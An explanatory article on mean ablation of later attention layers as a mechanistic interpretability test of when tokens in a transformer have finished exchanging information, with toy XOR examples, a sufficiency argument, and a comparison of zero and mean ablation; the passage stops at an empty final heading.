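# Mean ablation of later attention layers as a test of whether tokens have finished exchanging information

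## How does information move between tokens in a transformer?

Mean ablation of later attention layers is a test from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. It applies to transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate vector of numbers for each one. Many tasks depend on several tokens at once, so information has to move between their vectors, and only attention layers can move it. To run the test, researchers replace the output of every attention layer from some depth onward with that layer's average output over many inputs. If the model can still do its task, that is evidence that the tokens had exchanged the information it needed before that depth.

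### One name, from input to output

Given the prompt "Fact: George Brett plays the sport of", a model that has learned that Brett was a baseball player gives "baseball" a high probability as the next token. His name fills two tokens, "George" and "Brett". *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced sixteen open language models for research. The one with 2.8 billion parameters, for example, has 32 layers, 32 attention heads in each layer, and vectors of 2,560 numbers.

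The model begins with a lookup table, the embedding, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. At this stage the vector at the "Brett" position would be the same after "George", after "Jimmy" or at the start of a poem. The layers then run in order, numbered from 0, and each adds its results to the vector at every position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Write $x_t^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at position $t$ on entry to layer $\ell$, $a_t^{\ell}$ for the attention output and $m_t^{\ell}$ for the output of the MLP layer (the part of a layer that works on each position separately). Then

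$$x_t^{\ell+1} = x_t^{\ell} + a_t^{\ell} + m_t^{\ell}.$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it, because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it. The ablation test depends on this. If information about "George" reaches the "Brett" position in layer 1, it can still be there in layer 20 without any attention layer having to move it there again.

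After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities. The prediction "baseball" comes from the vector at "of", several tokens after the name George Brett, so information about him has to move to that position.

### What an attention head moves

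To produce its output at position $t$, an attention head multiplies the vector at each position $s$ that it can read by a matrix $W_V$, takes a weighted average of the results, and multiplies that average by a second matrix $W_O$. The weights $A_{t,s}$ form the attention pattern. They are never negative, and for each $t$ they sum to one. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for generating text, the head can read only position $t$ and the positions before it. Information can therefore move from "George" to "Brett" but not the reverse, so the last token of the name is the first position where the model can combine information from the whole name.

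The heads in a layer work independently and their outputs add up, so the attention output is a double sum over heads $h$ and source positions $s$:

$$a_t = \sum_{h}\sum_{s \le t} A^{h}_{t,s}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, \tilde{x}_s$$

Here $\tilde{x}_s$ is the residual stream at $s$ after normalisation, with the layer index omitted. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a case study of a transformer for the board game Othello, uses the same decomposition to trace what each earlier token contributed.

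Suppose one head at the "Brett" position gives weight 0.7 to "George", 0.2 to "Brett" and 0.1 to "Fact". The head applies the same linear function to each token's vector, and its output is the sum of the results multiplied by these weights. The "George" and "Fact" terms are information mixing, because they bring in information from other tokens. The "Brett" term is same-position attention, which only transforms what the position already held.

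A head uses different matrices to determine where it reads and what it writes. It multiplies the vector at $t$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query and the vector at each $s$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key is a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. (Pythia models also rotate queries and keys according to position, so distance affects the score.) Given these weights, $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head writes. A head with a weight of 0.7 on "George" might copy which name it is, only the fact that it is a first name, or almost nothing.

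Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating a head's choice of attention weights separately from the information it moves. If we run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns frozen, each head becomes a linear map from the vectors it reads to the vector it writes. All the nonlinearity of attention is therefore in how the head computes its weights.

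The attention weights can also carry information. Since they sum to one, a strong match between the query at "Brett" and the key at "George" lowers the weights on all other tokens, which changes the output even if the head writes very little from "George". Replacing the whole attention output removes this information as well as what the head writes directly from other tokens.

A well-studied example of mixing is the attention head that copies information from the previous token into each token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as half of a two-head mechanism for continuing repeated text. Once each token's vector contains information about the previous token, a head in a later layer can search for tokens by what came before them. In the name "George Brett", the same kind of head would copy information about "George" to the "Brett"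 position.

Copied information can stay separate from what a position already holds. Each head in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia works in only 80 dimensions (2,560 divided by 32 heads), which leaves room for different heads to write into different subspaces of the residual stream. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) works through the algebra for two heads in successive layers. After both have copied, the residual stream at one position is a sum of eight terms, the embeddings of four tokens and of their four positions, each rotated into a separate subspace. Two rounds of copying are enough for four tokens because the later head copies from a position that already holds a copied token. In the same way, information from the first token of a three-token name may reach the last token through the middle one, even if no head at the last position attends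 directly to the first.

### Why attention is the only channel

An MLP layer takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result and multiplies by another matrix. It uses the same matrices at every position but processes each vector separately, so $m_t = \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_t)$, with no sum over $s$. Normalisation rescales a vector before it enters a layer, using an average over that vector's 2,560 entries and never over positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both operations in this form. The embedding and the unembedding also process each position separately.

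A transformer without attention could therefore predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues study the smallest such model, which has an embedding, an unembedding and no layers between them. It can at best reproduce the statistics of word pairs, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". Adding MLP layers would let it compute a more complicated function of the current token, but it still couldn't use earlier tokens. Given our prompt, it would have to predict the next token from the word "of" alone.

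(There is one other path, outside the single pass through the network. When a model writes a long answer, each token it produces becomes an input to the next pass. A one-token answer such as "baseball" makes no use of this.)

How soon an MLP layer can use what attention has moved depends on the design of the model. In the sequential layout, the attention layer writes first and the MLP layer of the same number reads the updated vector. In the parallel layout, both read the vector that entered the layer, and the model adds both outputs at the end:

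$$\text{sequential:}\quad m_t^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}(x_t^{\ell} + a_t^{\ell}) \qquad\qquad \text{parallel:}\quad m_t^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}(x_t^{\ell})$$

Biderman and colleagues used the parallel layout for every Pythia model, while GPT-2 is sequential. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) notes this difference when comparing the two families. In Pythia, MLP layer 0 therefore depends only on the current token, so one could replace it with a second lookup table without changing the model's output.

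When a Pythia model processes "George Brett", attention heads in layer 0 at the "Brett" position can read the plain embedding of "George", while MLP layer 0 processes each name in isolation. In layer 1, heads at "Brett" can read the "George" vector again, now with the output of MLP layer 0 added. MLP layer 1 is the first that can respond to both names together, and MLP layer 2 is the first that can use what attention moved in layer 1. In a sequential model such as GPT-2, both of these MLP steps happen one layer earlier, so layer numbers from Pythia experiments do not carry over unchanged.

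### Why the tokens have to meet before the lookup

Even before tokens exchange information, the embedding of a name's last token often holds some hint of the athlete's sport, according to the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which ran the ablation test in a study of how a Pythia model recalls athletes' sports. The sport is easiest to identify from a rare surname with one famous bearer. But many people share a surname, and a token like "Duncan" may be a surname or a first name. The team says that for most athletes, the last token is not enough to determine the sport.

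Adding up separate hints from the first name and surname is not enough either. Suppose Al Gray and Bo Stone play baseball, while Al Stone and Bo Gray play basketball. Let a model give each first name a score $f$ and each surname a score $g$, and answer "baseball" when the total is positive and "basketball" when it is negative. The two baseball players require $f(\text{Al}) + g(\text{Gray}) > 0$ and $f(\text{Bo}) + g(\text{Stone}) > 0$, so the four scores together must sum to more than zero. The two basketball players require $f(\text{Al}) + g(\text{Stone}) < 0$ and $f(\text{Bo}) + g(\text{Gray}) < 0$, so the same four scores must sum to less than zero, which is impossible. This example is contrived, and adding hints would get a fair number of real names right, but a model that has memorised individual athletes needs something that responds to the combination of first name and surname.

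An MLP layer can detect a specific combination of first name and surname. In the simplest case, a neuron receives a signal of 1 if the first name is "George" and a signal of 1 if the surname is "Brett", and outputs only the amount by which their sum exceeds 1.5. It outputs 0 for George Washington or Jimmy Brett and 0.5 for George Brett, so it computes a logical AND. To do this, the neuron needs both signals in the one vector it reads, and attention has to bring them together there. Joining tokens into a word or entity in this way is called detokenization, and Lad and colleagues propose it as the first of four stages through which language models process text.

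The architecture does not determine where or when the two names are combined. Heads at "Brett" might copy information from "George" in layer 0 and nothing after that, or they might keep copying useful details for twenty layers. Heads at "of" might even collect the two names separately, so that they are combined there rather than at "Brett". An experiment therefore has to find the layer by which the position that looks up the fact has received all the information it needs from other tokens.

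### Ablation, masking and probes

One way to study how information moves between tokens is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with a value that the current input did not produce and comparing the model's performance with and without the change. The component may be a single head, an MLP layer or, in the test this report covers, the entire attention output of many layers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the three common replacements. If $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the component's output on input $x$, then zero ablation substitutes the zero vector, mean ablation substitutes the average of $\mathcal{A}(X')$ over a set of inputs $X'$, and resample ablation substitutes $\mathcal{A}(X')$ for one input $X'$ drawn at random. The experimenter has to choose the set that the inputs $X'$ come from, which is called the reference distribution.

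All three are what Li and Janson call total ablation, in which the replacement is statistically independent of the input and so carries no information about the current prompt to later layers. They differ in how far they push the residual stream from its usual values, which is the main reason to prefer the mean to zero.

*Successor Heads* (2023) distinguishes an attention head's direct effect on the model's prediction from its indirect effect through later components that use its output. The later-attention test replaces attention outputs in place, so it changes both effects.

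Attention masking, also called attention knockout, is a narrower intervention that prevents chosen positions from attending to chosen others, for instance "Brett" to "George". It sets the corresponding scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those attention weights zero. The remaining weights increase so that they still sum to one, and the head continues to move information from the unmasked positions.

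A linear probe is a linear classifier that an experimenter fits to a model's internal vectors without interfering with the model. For example, the experimenter can take the 2,560 numbers at the "Brett" position after some layer, do the same for many other athletes, and train a weighted sum of those numbers to predict the sport. If the probe succeeds on athletes outside its training set, the sport is linearly readable at that position and depth. Testing whether the model itself uses the information there requires an intervention.

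## How is the test run, and what does a pass prove?

To test whether "Brett" has received everything it needs from "George" by the start of layer 2, researchers can replace the attention outputs from that layer onward and check whether the vector at "Brett" still leads to "baseball". Running this test on many athletes gives an accuracy for that cut-off layer, and repeating it with different cut-offs gives a curve of accuracy by layer.

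### The procedure

1. Choose a task, a position and a readout. The task is a set of prompts with known answers. The position $t$ is the token whose vector should come to hold the answer. The readout turns that vector into an answer, and can be the model's own next-token prediction or a fixed linear classifier.
2. Run the intact model on prompts from the reference distribution and record the attention output at every layer and position.
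3. Average the recorded vectors over prompts, separately for each layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Call the averages $c_t^{\ell}$.
4. Choose a cut-off layer $k$.
5. Run the model on the test prompts. From layer $k$ to the last layer, add $c_t^{\ell}$ to the residual stream where the model would have added its attention output. Leave the MLP layers, the normalisation and all earlier attention as they are.
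6. Apply the readout at position $t$ and measure accuracy.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for every $k$ and plot accuracy against $k$.

In pseudocode, for a model with $L$ layers:

```
for l in 0 .. L-1:
    c[l] = mean over reference prompts of attention_output[l]   # one vector per position

for k in 0 .. L:
    correct = 0
    for prompt, answer in test_set:
        x = embed(prompt)
        for l in 0 .. L-1:
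            a = c[l] if l >= k else attention[l](x)
            x = x + a + mlp[l](x)        # sequential models: mlp[l](x + a)
        correct += (readout(x[t]) == answer)
    accuracy[k] = correct / size(test_set)
```

The averages come from the intact model, so one pass over the reference prompts is enough for all cut-offs. The MLP layers run again for each cut-off, on the vectors from the changed run.

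Step 3 only makes sense if each position holds the same kind of token in every prompt. An average at the seventh position means little if that position holds a surname in one prompt and "plays" in another. Experimenters therefore use a fixed template and either choose names with the same number of tokens or pad the shorter ones.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, runs almost the same sweep on three-digit addition, but uses zeros instead of averages. The introduction of *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) describes an earlier, related test that likewise skips the attention block in every layer after a chosen one.

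Yan scores only prompts that the intact model answers correctly, so the baseline is 100% by construction. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, use the same filter in their study of mental arithmetic and call the resulting score faithfulness. For an intact model $m$ and a modified model $s$, it is

$$\text{faithfulness}(s) = P\big(s(x) = y \mid m(x) = y\big).$$

Without the filter, a prompt whose answer the model never knew would look the same as a prompt whose answer the ablation destroyed.

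The run is the intact model when $k = L$, and the vector at $t$ cannot depend on any other token when $k = 0$. As $k$ increases, accuracy usually climbs from a floor to a plateau, and the smallest $k$ on the plateau is the earliest depth at which position $t$ has enough information. The experimenter has to decide how much accuracy the model can lose and still pass.

Accuracy can rise sharply when ablation starts just one layer later. In Yan's table of results, accuracy is near 0% when attention is ablated from layer 17 onward and at least 99.9% when ablation starts at layer 18. Yan's text puts the boundary one layer earlier, which may be because the main text numbers layers from 1 while the appendix seems to number them from 0. Cut-offs from different papers can be compared only when it is clear how each paper numbers its layers.

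### A worked example with two bits

Suppose two tokens carry the bits $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the task is to output their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Attention in layer 1 copies $a$ to the second token, which already holds $b$. MLP layer 2 then computes

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(a+b-1),$$

where $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. When $a+b$ is 0, 1 or 2, $y$ is 0, 1 or 0, as it should be. The readout answers 1 if $y$ is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below.

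With the cut-off at layer 2, $a$ has already arrived. The constants change nothing the MLP needs, and accuracy stays at 100%.

With the cut-off at layer 1, the second token receives the average of $a$, which is 0.5, instead of $a$. If $b = 0$, then $y = 0.5 - 0 = 0.5$. If $b = 1$, then $y = 1.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The output is 0.5 for all four inputs, so the readout's accuracy falls to chance, 50%.

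The floor would be higher if the bits were lopsided. If $a$ were 1 in 70% of prompts, the constant would be 0.7, and $y$ would be 0.7 for $b = 0$ and 0.3 for $b = 1$. These are the probabilities that the answer is 1 given $b$ alone, so the readout would be right 70% of the time without any information about the value of $a$ in a given prompt. Real networks will not behave this neatly, but the same caution applies to athletes. Because surnames are correlated with sport, a model choosing between three sports can be right more than a third of the time with no mixing. The accuracy at $k = 0$ is therefore a better floor than chance.

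The example also shows that the test can detect information a linear probe misses. A probe on the second token's vector as it enters layer 2 would stop at 75% because, as with Al Gray and Bo Stone, adding up separate scores for the two parts cannot get all four cases right. The vector still contains everything needed for the answer, and the ablation test gives 100% because the model's MLP still runs. Google DeepMind describes a similar gap for athletes, where the vector at the end of the name represents the combined name after layer 1, but the sport is still hard to read from it linearly.

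### The sufficiency argument

The same reasoning holds for any transformer. Write $\hat{x}_t^{\ell}$ for the residual stream in the run with replaced attention. On entry to layer $k$ nothing has changed yet, so $\hat{x}_t^{k} = x_t^{k}$. For every layer from $k$ on, in the parallel layout,

$$\hat{x}_t^{\ell+1} = \hat{x}_t^{\ell} + c_t^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(\hat{x}_t^{\ell}\big).$$

(In the sequential layout, the MLP layer reads $\hat{x}_t^{\ell} + c_t^{\ell}$.) The only position on the right-hand side is $t$. Substituting one layer into the next gives

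$$\hat{x}_t^{L} = F_{k,t}\big(x_t^{k}\big),$$

where $F_{k,t}$ depends on the model's weights and the constants, and is the same function for every prompt. If two prompts produce the same vector at $t$ on entry to layer $k$, they must get the same answer.

If the model still answers 95% of the test prompts correctly, $x_t^{k}$ held enough information to answer those 95%. The pass also shows that the model's own MLP layers can turn that information into the answer, with nothing from attention except a constant. This is a stronger result than showing that the information is present, because the test would fail if the vector contained both halves of a name in a form that none of the later MLP layers could use.

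$F_{k,t}$ is not fitted to the answers, so it avoids a common problem with probes, where a flexible classifier learns the task itself. A trained readout can reintroduce this problem. Google DeepMind avoided it by building its classifier from the model's weights, using the value and output matrices of one attention head in layer 16 and the unembedding vectors for the three sports.

One contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* distinguishes two uses of ablation. Ablating everything outside a proposed mechanism tests whether the mechanism is sufficient, and ablating the mechanism itself tests whether it is necessary. The cut-off test measures whether the embedding, the attention layers before $k$ and all the MLP layers are together sufficient. To show that the early attention layers are necessary, the experimenter must ablate them in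 a separate run and leave the later attention layers alone.

Yan explains why activation patching is not enough on its own. This related intervention overwrites a vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another. If the experimenter patches the last token's vector from "12 + 30" into a run on "45 + 21" and the model outputs 42, the vector controls the answer. But attention was still running in the later layers, so it could have supplied information common to both prompts, such as that the operation is addition, or transformed the patched vector through same-position attention. Yan therefore uses patching to locate the answer and the ablation sweep to check whether the model can finish without attention.

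### A pass does not show that mixing has stopped

In a variant of the two-bit model, attention layers 0 and 1 each add $a/2$ to the second token. The intact model works as before, since the halves sum to $a$. With the cut-off at layer 1, the second token gets $a/2$ from layer 0 and the constant 0.25 from layer 1, for a total of 0.25 or 0.75. The output $y$ is 0.25 when the answer is 0 and 0.75 when it is 1. Every output is still on the correct side of 0.5, so the model passes at 100%, even though layer 1 of the intact model moves information about $a$ on every prompt.

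The ablation made the outputs less decisive, which a measure of confidence would have detected but accuracy did not. Google DeepMind chose accuracy over a loss-based measure in its athlete study because it expected most of the later heads with large effects to amplify a sport signal that was already there, which lowers the loss without changing accuracy. Accuracy is a sensible measure for finding where the model first has enough information to answer, but it can miss later layers that contribute by strengthening that signal.

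In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues discuss what it could mean to call a component unimportant. It could mean that the model never uses the component's output. An experimenter could test that by replacing the output with enormous numbers, but in practice this would wreck the model. Chan and colleagues think it is more useful to claim that the output carries no task-relevant information about the current input, even if the model relies on the output having its usual range of values. They prefer to test this with resample ablation. A pass on the cut-off test supports an even weaker claim. In the model with two half-copies, layer 1's attention output carries relevant information about the input, but the model can do without it.

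Late attention can even make answers worse. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and counted a model as correct if it scored the right answer above the one that would fit without "not". They then restricted attention heads from a chosen layer onward to reading their own position and the first token, which carries no meaningful content. With the best starting layer, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. Since the heads could still read their own position, the late layers had probably been bringing in information from other tokens that pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

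The gain is somewhat overstated, since Zhou and colleagues report the best of all cut-offs. But with 162 distinct questions in four templates each, picking the best-scoring layer should add a few points rather than seventeen.

At that same cut-off, accuracy on the prompts without "not" was almost back to the intact model's 95.2%. Someone who tested only those prompts would have recorded a pass and might have concluded that the remaining attention layers did nothing. Filtering for prompts the intact model gets right would also have hidden the effect, because every improvement comes from a prompt the intact model gets wrong.

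### Why ablate all later layers together?

Replacing one layer's attention at a time can be misleading when several layers can do the same job, even though it looks more precise. In the model with two half-copies, ablating either layer 0 or layer 1 alone leaves accuracy at 100%, so neither layer seems to matter. Ablating both lowers accuracy to 50%.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) found this kind of redundancy in a trained language model. The task was number agreement, in which the model has to match one word (the target) to the singular or plural form of another (the cue). Blocking the target's attention to the cue in any single layer had basically no effect, but blocking it in layers 6 to 10 together had nearly the full effect of this kind of intervention.

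That full effect was only a drop of about 10%. Performance fell much more when the experimenters stopped all tokens from attending to the cue, which means some of the information had reached the target through other words. Masking one connection leaves these indirect routes open, but replacing the whole attention output at the target blocks them, because every route to the target must end with attention there.

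*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) shows that a single-layer sweep can be hard to interpret. It measures how often a 28-layer model follows a shortcut based on names when the names in a prompt have been swapped, and replaces the outputs of all 16 heads in one layer at a time with their averages. The intact model followed the shortcut 66.9% of the time. Ablating a layer lowered this by five percentage points or more for only six layers, and the largest drop, at layer 12, was to 54.7%. The small effects could mean that attention contributes little to the shortcut, or that many layers contribute and compensate for one another. The study's head-by-head results favour the second explanation, since the ten heads with the largest effects account for only 29% of the summed effect of all heads that promote the shortcut.

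Many researchers compromise by blocking a few neighbouring layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) blocks attention to certain tokens in the final two layers rather than one, to keep information from leaking between positions. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, slide a window of seven layers through a model that processes video and sound. A window helps locate the layers where a particular transfer usually happens. But if the model recovers after the window, the experimenter cannot tell whether the information arrived before it or a later layer moved it.

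Ablating every attention layer from $k$ to the end removes that ambiguity. The sufficiency argument also requires it, since a single working attention layer after $k$ would make the final vector depend on other positions again. However, ablating all these layers disturbs the network much more, so a failure is harder to interpret than a pass.

### Why the position matters

A variant of the original two-bit model adds a third token, "=", and has four layers, numbered 0 to 3. Attention in layer 3 copies the finished answer from the second token to "=", where the model makes its prediction. The curve depends on where the experimenter reads the answer.

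| Cut-off layer $k$ | Accuracy at the second token | Accuracy at "=" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 (nothing replaced) | 100% | 100% |

Mixing can end before layer 2 for the second token, but it has to continue through layer 3 for "=", because the answer reaches that token in layer 3.

The athlete prompts have the same structure. In the Pythia model, attention heads from layer 16 onward at the last token, "of", read the sport from the end of the athlete's name. Mean-ablating all attention from layer 2 onward keeps the sport from reaching "of", so the model fails to predict it even if "Brett" already held all the information needed to identify the sport. Google DeepMind therefore applied its classifier directly at the last token of the name.

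The experimenter can also replace attention outputs only at "Brett" and let the rest of the model run normally. This allows the experimenter to use the ordinary next-token prediction, but a pass would no longer show that the model had combined information from the two names at "Brett" rather than at "of".

If the readout is at "Brett" itself, also replacing attention outputs at other positions from layer $k$ on makes no difference, because no later layer at "Brett" takes input from those positions. Running the test both ways should give identical results, so comparing them is a convenient check on the code.

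Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that different groups of tokens finish passing on information at different layers. In a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, they deleted tokens from the sequence after a given layer so that no later layer could read them. For multiple-choice questions about a video, they could delete the video and audio tokens after layer 26 and the question text, except the answer options, after layer 29. With all of these deleted, accuracy on speech-recognition questions was 49.75%, compared with 50.25% for the intact model. When the prompt instead contained separate images and sound clips to match, they could delete the candidate matches after layer 25 but had to keep the item being matched until layer 31.

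## Why use the mean instead of zero, and which mean?

Replacing later attention outputs with zeros would also stop information from moving between tokens, without requiring any recorded averages. The sufficiency argument still works, since it only requires the replacement to be the same on every prompt. Yan's model could still add with attention zeroed from layer 18 onward, and this result counts at least as much as passing the test with averages. The choice matters when the model fails, because a failure could mean either that the information had not arrived or that it had arrived but the replacement values disrupted the layers that use it. Zeros usually cause more of this disruption than averages do.

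### What each replacement removes

We can split the attention output at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ into its average over the reference distribution and its deviation from that average on prompt $x$:

$$a_t^{\ell}(x) = c_t^{\ell} + \delta_t^{\ell}(x)$$

The average $c_t^{\ell}$ is the same on every prompt, so it cannot reveal whether the first name was "George" or "Jimmy". Anything in the attention output that depends on the first name is in $\delta_t^{\ell}(x)$. Mean ablation removes the deviation and keeps the average, while zero ablation removes both. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses the same split for single heads. (The deviation also includes same-position attention, so mean ablation removes some processing that moves no information between tokens.)

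*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) reports an argument against using zeros from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. If a head always adds 100 to the residual stream, zeroing it could badly damage the model even though the head's output never depends on the input. In the paper's experiment, replacing the outputs of a model's first-layer heads with their averages over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so these heads contributed little besides a constant.

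The two-bit model can be extended to include such a head. As before, attention in layer 1 copies $a$ to the second token, which already holds $b$. A head in layer 2 now writes $s = 1$ on every prompt, and MLP layer 3 computes

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(a+b+s-1) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(a+b+s-2).$$

When $s = 1$, this is the earlier XOR formula. With the cut-off at layer 2, mean ablation replaces $s$ with its average, which is also 1, so nothing changes. Zero ablation sets $s$ to 0, so the output is 1 only when both bits are 1.

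| $a$ | $b$ | Correct answer | Output with the mean ($s=1$) | Output with zero ($s=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zero ablation makes the model compute AND instead of XOR, so accuracy falls from 100% to 25%, which is worse than guessing. But both bits had reached the second token before the cut-off, and the head in layer 2 carried no information about either. An experimenter who used zeros would wrongly conclude that the second token still needed information from the rest of the prompt.

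Training can easily produce this arrangement because it adjusts the head's constant and the MLP's thresholds together, and the loss depends only on their combined effect.

### Why attention produces constants

Softmax forces an attention head's weights to sum to one, even when none of the tokens it can read is useful. Many heads then put most of their weight on a single token, often the first, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) shows this in a one-layer, one-head model trained on a task with a special trigger token. In 1,000 test examples, every position except the trigger gave almost all its weight to the first token, with hardly any variation between examples. Replacing the softmax with a ReLU, which doesn't have this constraint, produced a model that did about as well on the task but put almost no weight on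 the first token.

In a decoder-only transformer, the first token cannot read any other token, so its vector at each layer is the same in every prompt that begins with that token. A head that gives it a weight of 0.95 writes nearly the same vector everywhere, with small additions from the other tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the part of the attention output that comes from sinks as nearly identical across positions and inputs, so that it works like a constant bias. The survey also reports that the sinks disappeared when researchers trained a GPT-2 model with an explicit attention bias, in the form of an extra learned key and value. This suggests that the model otherwise uses sinks to supply a bias.

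Researchers disagree about how large these constants are. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token's value vector is near zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the output. In that case, zeroing the head would do little harm.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found that both kinds of sink exist. They first show that a head can use a sink to produce almost no output only if the sink's value vector is small. If the head gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight and its output has length at most $\eta$, then

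$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\eta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $V_{\max} = 10$, for example, the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.63.

Fesser and colleagues then examined DINOv2-G, an image transformer. In its early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary tokens. In deeper layers, another group of sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector at every position. Removing these sinks' contribution changed the model's final vectors. Replacing a sink's value with another sink's did much less harm than replacing it with an ordinary token's. For this group, a typical sink value is a better replacement than zero.

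A vector that is the same at every position can still differ between inputs. Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer model to add a rotated copy of one selected token to all the others, and it learned to do this through a sink. Mean ablation would correctly remove this information. In an image model, every position can attend to every other, so a sink may have gathered information from the whole image. The first token of a decoder-only language model cannot gather information from other tokens, but a sink at a later token could gather it from the tokens before it.

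### What happens when the constant disappears

In the extended two-bit model, removing the constant shifts the MLP's input relative to its thresholds. Removing a constant can also change the scale of every other signal, because the input to each later layer is normalised (divided by its length, up to a fixed factor).

Suppose later attention adds a constant of length 30, at right angles to the rest of the vector, which has length 10. The total length is $\sqrt{30^2 + 10^2} \approx 31.6$. Zero ablation reduces it to 10, so after normalisation every remaining signal is 3.16 times as strong. The neuron described earlier outputs the amount by which the "George" and "Brett" signals together exceed 1.5. In the intact model each signal is 1, so the neuron activates only when both are present. After zero ablation each signal is 3.16, so "George" alone, as in George Washington, produces an output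 of 1.66. The neuron now responds to either name, even though the ablation hasn't changed the information about the names.

The numbers in this example are large, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports what may be the same effect in a trained language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The paper's method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. It searches for subcomponents such that the model needs only a few of them on any input, even when an adversary chooses which of the others to remove.

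After the prompt "< u , v", the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. This prediction depended on attention carrying information about the opening bracket to the "v" position. Removing the relevant attention output subcomponents at "v" lowered the probability to 0.015 when done in layer 1 and to 0.02 when done in layer 2. In layer 3, Bushnaq and colleagues removed the attention output subcomponents except one they describe as a "bias", and the probability fell only to 0.498. Removing the bias subcomponent essentially destroyed the prediction.

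Since layers 0 to 3 are all the layers this model has, this is close to a cut-off test at layer 3. The model nearly passes if the experimenter keeps the bias, but fails if the experimenter removes the bias too. By contrast, keeping only one subcomponent in layer 2 did not help, and the probability still fell below 0.001 when an adversary chose how to ablate the unneeded parts of the model. Layer 2 was evidently moving information that the prediction needed.

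Bushnaq and colleagues think the layer 3 subcomponent probably matters because it sets the typical size of later activations. They infer this from its strong connections to many later subcomponents. The evidence comes from one prompt, and they removed parts of weight matrices rather than replacing attention outputs with averages.

An independent researcher found a more striking difference while studying Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12. This second network rewrites each of the model's internal vectors at that layer as a combination of a few learned features. One feature seemed to detect the second occurrence of a repeated token. Each of the 2,000 test sequences had a random prefix, two tokens A and B, a short gap and then A again. The table gives the change in the feature's activation when the researcher ablated one attention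 head in layer 12.

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

The researcher had half-drafted a write-up naming head 3 as the source of the feature before trying the mean. The result covers one model and one layer. The pattern held across three training runs of the autoencoder, but the researcher cautions that the exact effect sizes come from one run. Many heads may also each contribute a little, or other heads may take over when one is ablated.

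There is another reason not to rule out head 3. The averages came from the same 2,000 sequences, all of which end in a repeated token. If head 3 outputs a signal on all of them that the token has appeared before, the average includes that signal, and mean ablation leaves it in place. Using averages from ordinary text would remove most of it. So the experiment shows that zero and mean ablation can disagree completely, but not that zero ablation gave the wrong answer.

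### When zero and the mean agree

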